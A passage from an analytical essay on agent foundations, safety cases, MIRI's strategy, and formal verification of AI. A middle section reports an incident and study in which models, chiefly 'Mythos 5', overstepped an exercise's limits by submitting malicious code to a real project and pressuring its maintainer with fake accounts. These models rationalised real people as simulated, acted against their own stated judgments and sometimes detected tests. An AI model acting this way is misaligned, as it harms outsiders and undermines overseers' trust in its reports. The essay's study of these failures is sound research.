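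The two historical analogies also support different claims, and neither is close to an example of prediction. Shannon's tree led to a particular kind of machine, as precise specification requires. Probability theory gave people concepts they could use with many designs, which is closer to deconfusion.

### Safety cases

Developers may need some of these concepts even if they never intend to build an agent from a theory, for example to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aerospace and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is among the papers on how to adapt them to the most advanced AI.

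Long (2026) argues in the post *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that this approach is not an alternative to agent foundations, even though it relies on decades of practical experience. Long explains that engineers first have to draw a boundary around the system. If they draw it too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider only harm from its intended use. Long claims that for advanced AI, these steps immediately raise the scientific problems that agent foundations already studies.

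If a coding agent that can rent servers, write other programs and send messages to people writes a second agent, someone has to decide whether that agent falls inside the system's boundary. Nayebi's and Hudson's designs for correctable agents both depend on the answer but leave it to the designers. The operating conditions are just as hard to specify in advance, because the agent's own actions change them. The concept of "intended use" treats misuse as something only a user can do, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal could cause harm even when its user does everything right.

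An engineer could settle many of these questions by restricting the agent. For example, it may use only three listed tools, may not start other programs, and must run on one machine. The safety case then covers only this restricted system and does not need a deep theory of agency. This approach seems good for today's narrower products, but it works less well as developers remove the restrictions, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

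Some people in AI safety doubt that the right model is safety engineering, which developed mainly to manage very complicated systems whose parts engineers understand. A trained network has a fairly simple structure, but nobody understands its parts well, and it may work against the people checking it. If these critics are right, solving the problems of definition would remove one obstacle to a convincing safety case but leave a larger one. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* raises a related doubt about whether anyone can give strong assurances for language models, which nobody designed for formal verification, or do so soon enough.

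### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI itself no longer expects the theory to be ready in time. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes several earlier changes of direction. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research.

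In December 2020 Soares wrote that this later effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This statement was about the work that began in 2017, although people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. The 2024 update is broader and says that alignment has made little progress compared with what is necessary, "including at MIRI".

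Outsiders had already noticed the change of mood. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

MIRI gives two main reasons for choosing policy. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and policymakers more willing to take extinction seriously than it had thought. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says MIRI now hoped for agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. The strategy update calls policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but rates every other plan MIRI knows of lower.

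MIRI still held that theory should come first, but it no longer expected its own research to keep pace with AI development. If people must understand these systems before building them, and the understanding won't come soon, they should delay the building. MIRI's lower expectations do count against its 2014 agenda in one respect, since it had selected the problems partly because they looked tractable. Soares and Yudkowsky have become more pessimistic still, and believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer people to enhance human cognition first and let the enhanced humans solve the problem.

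The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would then continue as independent researchers. MIRI's output in 2026 includes a memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance and a news channel called AI StopWatch.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the 2024 update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Long's account of what goes wrong when engineers try to write a safety case for an advanced AI suggests where such frameworks might be useful.

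## Whether results about ideal agents apply to trained neural networks

When MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda, people could still hope to build advanced AI around a theory of good reasoning. Today's most capable systems are trained neural networks, and nobody writes down how they reason. Practitioners saw this problem early and doubted that MIRI's mathematics would apply. Researchers have since proved some theorems that cover trained systems and measured how closely those systems resemble the agents in the theory.

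### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still unpublished, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

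The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

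Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It called its view of the research's relevance particularly tentative. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress, so their lack of enthusiasm is weaker evidence against the research than it looks. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the yearly amount it had first turned down.

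### Dewey's estimates

In 2017, Dewey explained these doubts in more detail and reported finding no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired their work, but inspiration is a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind.

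Dewey also thought that a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The concepts used to describe ideal agents might not fit trained networks either. Someone might correctly describe a network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's method and still learn nothing about how the network will fail.

Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance after accounting for that other research. The lower figure therefore reflects Dewey's hopes for the alternatives, especially training AI to reason the way people do, as well as doubts about the mathematics. Dewey still wanted some of this work to continue, and thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view only a 1% chance of being closer to the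 truth.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and searching a tree of actions. He considered the Bayesian justifications that researchers give for machine learning methods better examples of useful theory. Soares also compared the mistakes MIRI worried about to a decision in the early 1970s about the programming language C. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and this has caused security flaws ever since. The example shows that a small early choice can do lasting damage, but not that avoiding such choices takes a new theory, because storing the length was a known alternative.

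### How precise a theory has to be

Shah worries that errors build up when people extend an imprecise theory. This worry depends on how many steps separate the theory from the system it is meant to make safe. Shah counts at least two, because MIRI's theory would have to change how researchers do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe system.

One reader replied that the theory of logic gates is slightly wrong about real transistors, some of which fail, but chip engineers allow for the failures and build many more levels on top. A theory of reasoning could support further levels in the same way if it had known margins of error. Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful, since existing theories of why deep learning generalises give tight bounds only in special cases.

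The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* adds that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to systems that weren't built using it. This seems to be the most serious problem today. The theory of logic gates applies to a circuit because an engineer arranged the transistors to behave like gates, but nobody arranges a neural network to behave like an ideal reasoner.

Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy, as biology is. AI researchers had often tried to formalise how people think, but this did not always produce the most capable system. Deep learning suggests that the best way to get good rules of reasoning is usually to learn them. Christiano also questioned whether puzzles about decision theory are part of the practical problem. People may not have a decision theory or a utility function, so an AI might be able to help them without having one.

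In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo named one side of the disagreement "realism about rationality". A realist in this sense thinks intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can calculate from a short equation. Ngo thought it was more like evolutionary fitness, which depends on an organism's whole body and environment.

Demski answered that fitness was the better comparison and that it supported MIRI's position. Nobody can write down an equation for a particular animal's fitness, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution to explain why animals resemble one another. Shah replied that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even if fitness is a fascinating subject.

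Ngo then restated the objection with an analogy to biology. Biologists didn't discover evolution by imagining a perfectly fit organism, and the idea of one may not even make sense. A theory of perfect rationality could have the same fault. Demski partly agreed, but described agent foundations as an attempt to make an inherited ideal more realistic. Logical induction, for example, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, which a perfect reasoner would never need to do. It is computable but still takes a massive amount of computing power.

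### How these judgments have fared

The advisers' condition now looks close to true, since deep learning has produced the leading systems. This makes their pessimism more relevant but doesn't confirm it. Some formal ideas have since worked with neural networks. AssistanceZero trained a network to play an assistance game, and adding Hudson's formula for a corrigible goal to language models' prompts changed their behavior. But each uses a single formal idea, and neither is the complete description of reasoning that Dewey asked about.

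Dewey's preferred alternative has done much better in practice, since developers now train their products on human writing and human judgments. Ngo, however, has changed position and now endorses something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay criticised. Learning from people turned out to be an excellent way to make capable systems, but that does not settle what theory people need to understand those systems.

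### Training selects behavior

A designer can give AIXI a goal by writing a reward into its formula. A trained network gets its goal, if it has one, much less directly. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes an action *a* in situation *s*, receives a reward *R*, and the training program changes the network's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

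Here π is the probability that the network takes that action, and α sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. The reward is only a number that scales the change, and the formula does not copy the reward function into the network.

This is why the agent in the coin experiment could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Because the coin was always at the end of the level, a reward for reaching the end would have changed the weights in the same way, given the same starting weights and random choices. No one could tell by examining the agent which goal the designers had specified. The agent's behavior when someone moves the coin depends on other things, such as the network's structure and starting weights.

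A theorem about an agent that maximises some reward applies to a trained network only if the network has learned to maximise that reward. Skalse and colleagues' results about hackable rewards apply more widely, because they compare policies without assuming anything about how those policies were produced. But the results don't predict which policy training will produce.

A more recent case involves much more capable systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model could also access the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.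 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts at the task and could try to make progress by attacking outsiders.

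| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

One explanation is that training favoured completed tasks, and that some models learned to complete them even when that meant breaking the limits their developers intended. Järviniemi and colleagues lean toward this explanation but call their evidence relatively indirect, because they lack information about how the companies trained the models.

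The low figures also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Anthropic models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, which is more encouraging. But they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better goals or from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning described its tools' output as fabricated in 89% of runs.

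### World models in capable agents

Some theorems avoid the gap between specified and learned goals by assuming only that an agent performs well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

The agent in this setting receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no reward. The agent can see the state and can get from any state to any other.

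The proof works by offering the agent choices and watching which it takes. Suppose a diamond press sometimes breaks when it runs fast, and the agent can repair it. We ask the agent to run the press fast ten times. It succeeds if it pushes a blue button first and the press then breaks at most *k* times, or if it pushes a red button first and the press then breaks more than *k* times.

If the press breaks 30% of the time, there is a 38% chance of at most two breakages and a 65% chance of at most three. A perfect agent therefore presses red when *k* is 2 and blue when *k* is 3. The switch at three out of ten shows that the agent's choices reflect a breakage rate of about 30%, although nobody asked it for a prediction.

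For a transition with true probability *P*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The 30% breakage rate could be inferred to within about 9 percentage points from an agent that handles sequences of 51 subgoals perfectly, or from one that attempts sequences of 501 subgoals and succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Competence at long sequences of subgoals is therefore strong evidence that an agent has an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails.

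The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the press explodes once in a thousand fast runs, the bound for the same two agents is about 0.6 percentage points, or six times the true rate. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat explosions as impossible. The theorem also doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

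The original assumptions were a serious limitation because real agents see only part of their surroundings and often act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents. It also shows that, for the result to hold, the agent needs to handle only goals that combine two alternatives.

*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes another extension, which requires good performance only on average across a set of test tasks. It turns predictions into bets. Suppose two situations look identical now, but the agent's earlier observations show that an event has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other. The agent wins 1 point for a correct bet. If it remembers nothing that separates the situations, it must use the same mixture of bets in both, and whatever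 mixture it chooses, it averages 0.4 points less than an agent that can tell them apart. An agent with a smaller shortfall must therefore have kept some of the relevant information.

Nayebi uses a thermostat to show the limits of such results. A thermostat controls the temperature well by comparing the current reading with a set point, so success on that task doesn't require a model of what will happen later. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions that its tasks never test.

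Nayebi also proves that two agents with minimal solutions to the same tasks have internal states that map onto each other. This could help with ontology identification, since it suggests that a concept in one agent has a counterpart in another. But in the general result, the map can be arbitrarily complicated, and a trained network may contain a lot of information that its tasks don't need.

These theorems are probably the best reply to the claim that mathematics about agents can't apply to trained networks, but they don't address the question that matters most for specification, which is what goal a system has. A proof that a system can predict where carbon atoms will go, for example, doesn't show whether its goal is to make diamond. Richens and colleagues infer an agent's model of the world from its actions and a goal it has been given, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the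 goal from the agent's actions and a model of the world. The new results therefore assume that the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do, and they also assume that the observer has already divided the world into states.

### Whether language models have utility functions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which outcome it preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent.

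They fitted the answers to a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking, with some noise, explains most of the answers.

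Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. The chance of a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each preference were an independent coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of their findings were disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above people.

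The case that trained networks have utilities is stronger than critics of ideal-agent models might have expected, but it has limits. The question format doesn't allow the answer "I can't compare these", so it can't easily distinguish a network with complete preferences from one with incomplete preferences that has to answer anyway. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on that difference. A network could also rank outcomes consistently because it has learned to judge which ones most people would call better.

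The largest gap is between a model's answers and its actions. Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently does not necessarily act to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Knowing that a model's answers fit a utility function is therefore only a first step toward predicting what it will do with a real task and tools.

### Goals in ordinary language

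The main practical alternative to a formal specification is to describe good behavior in words and train the model to follow the description. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known examples. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, so that a user can't override the company's basic rules. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on explaining its reasons, which is meant to help the model handle cases the document doesn't cover. Developers can use such a document to write training examples and to grade the model's answers, often with another model.

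This approach avoids some long-standing problems with formal specifications. Nobody has to define "diamond" in terms of nuclei and bonds, because a language model has already learned how people use the word. Mazeika and colleagues note that interest in teaching values to machines declined because many researchers came to believe that language models already approximated shared norms.

Dewey's 2017 case for learning from people relied on Christiano's argument that a wide range of interpretations of what people want would be acceptable. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano compared the acceptable interpretations to a wide crater around the right one. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which should gradually bring it closer to the right interpretation.

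Christiano's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a goal must be perfect from the start. It fits badly with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a goal that leaves out one thing people value can end in disaster. Their robot pursues its goal as far as it can, while Christiano's system keeps consulting people. Which conclusion applies to a trained model depends on which of these it has learned to do.

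Writing the goal in words doesn't remove the gap between specified and learned goals. A written goal affects the network through the same kind of training as any other goal, by making some answers more likely and others less. If two readings of "respect the limits of the task" would earn the same grades on every training example, training on those grades can't favour one over the other. Training does change the goal to some extent. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios, though this result is mainly about what the model answers.

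### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

People who favour ordinary language often add that a sufficiently capable model will understand what they mean. Järviniemi and colleagues' study of the July incident allows a fairly direct test of this claim, because it compared what models did with what they answered in the same situation.

Agents that work on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool responses, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

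With about four additions, the model began to usually answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

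The claim about understanding is largely right, but it isn't enough. When asked, the models could usually work out what their instructions prohibited, but in many attacks they never raised the matter themselves. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Requiring a model to answer such questions before it acts may not solve this, because Mythos 5's answers became less reliable as it came closer to doing damage. The further it got into the task, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated.

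Mythos 5's reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent that was part of the exercise. A person who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so it shouldn't have made that conclusion more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", since a merely careless model should have made some mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

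A standard ideal agent can't reason this way, because it has separate functions for how likely things are and how good they are, and the second never changes the first. The nearest case in the theory is Armstrong's workshop robot, which asks its owner a leading question because a faulty learning rule lets it choose the answer it prefers. That model does describe a system that gains by steering its own conclusions, but nobody used it to predict this incident.

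The bias also makes the learned goal harder to identify. Mythos 5 may have an acceptable goal and distorted beliefs about who is real, or it may care more about finishing the task than about the people it harms and make excuses for this. Both explanations predict the same attacks, so behavior alone can't distinguish them, as in the tea drinker example. Reading the model's reasoning would normally help, but the bias affects that reasoning.

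## Proving that a system meets its specification

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though, when asked, it could usually say that its instructions prohibited this. Testers found the problem by running the model, but a test covers only the situations that somebody tries. A proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow, so some researchers want developers to prove that a system is safe before deploying it. This requires a specification, which most formal work on goals tries to supply, and a proof that the particular system satisfies it.

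### A property of a program and a property of the world

Suppose a program stores a message in ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9, and reads back the first *n* of them. Its whole specification is that it never reads outside its memory, which means that every slot number *i* it reads satisfies 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9.

Proving that a program meets its specification is separate from writing the specification. Suppose the program rejects any *n* above 10, sets *i* to 0, and then repeatedly reads slot *i* and adds 1 to *i* while *i* is less than *n*. Since *i* starts at 0 and only grows, it is never negative. When the program reads a slot, *i* is less than *n*, and *n* is at most 10, so *i* is at most 9. This argument covers every possible message. If the programmer forgets to reject large values of *n*, the proof of the same specification fails, even though a test with *n* = 3 still passes.

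"Harms no one" is much harder to specify. In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter imagined a program whose innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server online. Programmers can prove that their own software resists attack because they know what it should do. To prove that it threatens nothing else, they would need to describe everything else it might affect and every way it could do damage. The commenter thought biology would be harder still, since people at least have the database server's exact code.

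### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for proving properties of the second kind. The parts are shown here for an invented factory robot.

| Part | What it must supply | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects everything the specification mentions | The arm moves at up to 0.6 metres per second and stops within half a second when someone comes within 1.5 metres. Nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second |
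| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | A moving arm never touches a person |
| Verifier | A proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that others can check | The calculation below |

In the half-second before the arm stops, the person and the arm can together cover at most

$$2\times0.5+0.6\times0.5=1.3\text{ metres},$$

so they can't meet while the arm is moving. The model doesn't predict where anyone will walk. It allows any movement up to the speed limit, and the proof has to work for all of them, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people whose behavior is too complicated to predict.

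If someone runs at 3 metres per second, they and the robot's arm can together cover 1.8 metres, and the arm may hit them. The proof contains no mistake, but it shows only that the robot is safe if the world behaves as the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain how to allow for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

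$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε at one in 100,000, this is about 99% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 100,000 steps. The true figure may be higher, because a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong. But ε has to hold for the actions the system chooses, and a planner that searches hard for plans that look good in the model may choose the ones where the model is wrong, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

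Unlike most reward functions, a safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely. One example is "Fill the cauldron with a probability of at least 99%." Once Mickey's broom in *Fantasia* was 99.9% sure the cauldron was full, it would gain nothing by fetching another bucket, although it would still be allowed to.

Verification ranges from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier at least measures how much it has left unchecked. The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs instead of analyzing the AI itself. For example, an opaque AI could propose a bridge design along with a proof that the design meets the safety rules, and a simple program could check the proof.

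### The objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Its example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The lander's engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

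Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over testing, where people may not notice what they have assumed. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model may be unreadable to people and only has to be accurate about the plan the AI carries out, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do.

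Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze couldn't work out how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use separate approximations for each kind of problem and fill the gaps with measurements. A proof about a real machine would have to rely on those measurements too.

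Dickson's second main objection is that the worst harms are too complex to model or even define. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone might have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Misinformation may be harder to define than disease, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

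One commenter called the virus example a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of human bodies. They also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These properties are useful and much easier to state than "harms no one". But a synthesiser that provably can't make anything on the list may still make a dangerous virus that isn't on it.

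Large neural networks are hard to verify even when the specification is clear. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of verifying what one's own outputs mean are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Omohundro's general answer to such results is that designers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. That works well for ordinary software, but developers choose neural networks for their abilities, and nobody yet knows how to get those from a design that is easy to verify.

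A promising compromise is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a neural network controls the frequency of a power grid, and *x* is the distance from the correct frequency. If the verifier can show that one step of the controller never increases *x* when *x* is at most 0.5, then a grid that starts within 0.5 stays there forever. This proves the result without having to follow every possible future. Here *x* is the certificate. Real grids need far more complicated certificates, which researchers can train another network to find.

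Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A factory could have changed a chip, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer it runs on. Checking might require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro hopes for hardware that reveals tampering, but this would only protect equipment that people know about. When another commenter suggested that a hostile AI might secretly build its own infrastructure, Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge".

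### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that governments would then agree to let powerful AI operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

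ARIA has given up both parts of that plan in their original form. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems for the work. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said the programme would probably have found no team worth funding, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026 it also considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. It cancelled the second round of funding for uses such as energy grids but let existing projects of that kind finish.

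Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists continuing theoretical work, including Mirco Giacobbe's research on certificates for systems that involve chance.

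Dickson predicted that results would look much more like existing verified software than like proofs about the physical world, and the programme has moved in that direction. This shift is only weak evidence for Dickson's argument, because ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failed attempt to model the world. ARIA still hopes to return to physical systems as its tools improve. Nobody has yet shown that the full framework works for a powerful general-purpose AI.

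### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Verified software used to be rare because proofs took experts so long. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system), whose original verification took about 20 person-years. In a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real vehicles, including a piloted helicopter. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 stops applications from learning information without authorisation on a common family of processors. Like the other seL4 proofs, it depends on a published list of assumptions.

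AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them unusual inputs to make them crash. Claude turned those tests into theorems and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

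EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems showing that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The theorems apply to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux, so they too depend on a model, but it is far more accurate than any model of a city or a human body.

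Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, but nobody has to read them or trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program, itself verified, and that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense because the checker will reject it. People still have to read the theorem statements.

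These statements were unusually easy to write because the tests already existed and "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library. But "doesn't crash" leaves out most of what users want. For example, a login function that accepts every password could meet that requirement. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can supply proofs on a large scale, though we learn little from it about how to write harder specifications.

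### Choosing what to prove

AI systems can now prove much deeper theorems too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which mathematicians had been working on together since 2024. Mathematicians already had a proof on paper, but AI has since proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before.

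This means a shortage of people who can prove theorems is no longer much of an obstacle to research on formal goals. Someone who proposes a new definition of corrigibility can ask an AI to derive the definition's consequences or look for a case where it fails, and may learn within days that it permits something absurd.

But a correct theorem may not mean what its paper's title suggests. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that safety, trust and human-level generality are incompatible, but it defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. A machine that silently poisons a reservoir would count as safe because it has claimed nothing false. The definition also makes an assistant unsafe if it gets a single date wrong. The theorem may reveal something important about truthfulness, but it doesn't show that a highly capable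 AI has to hurt anyone.

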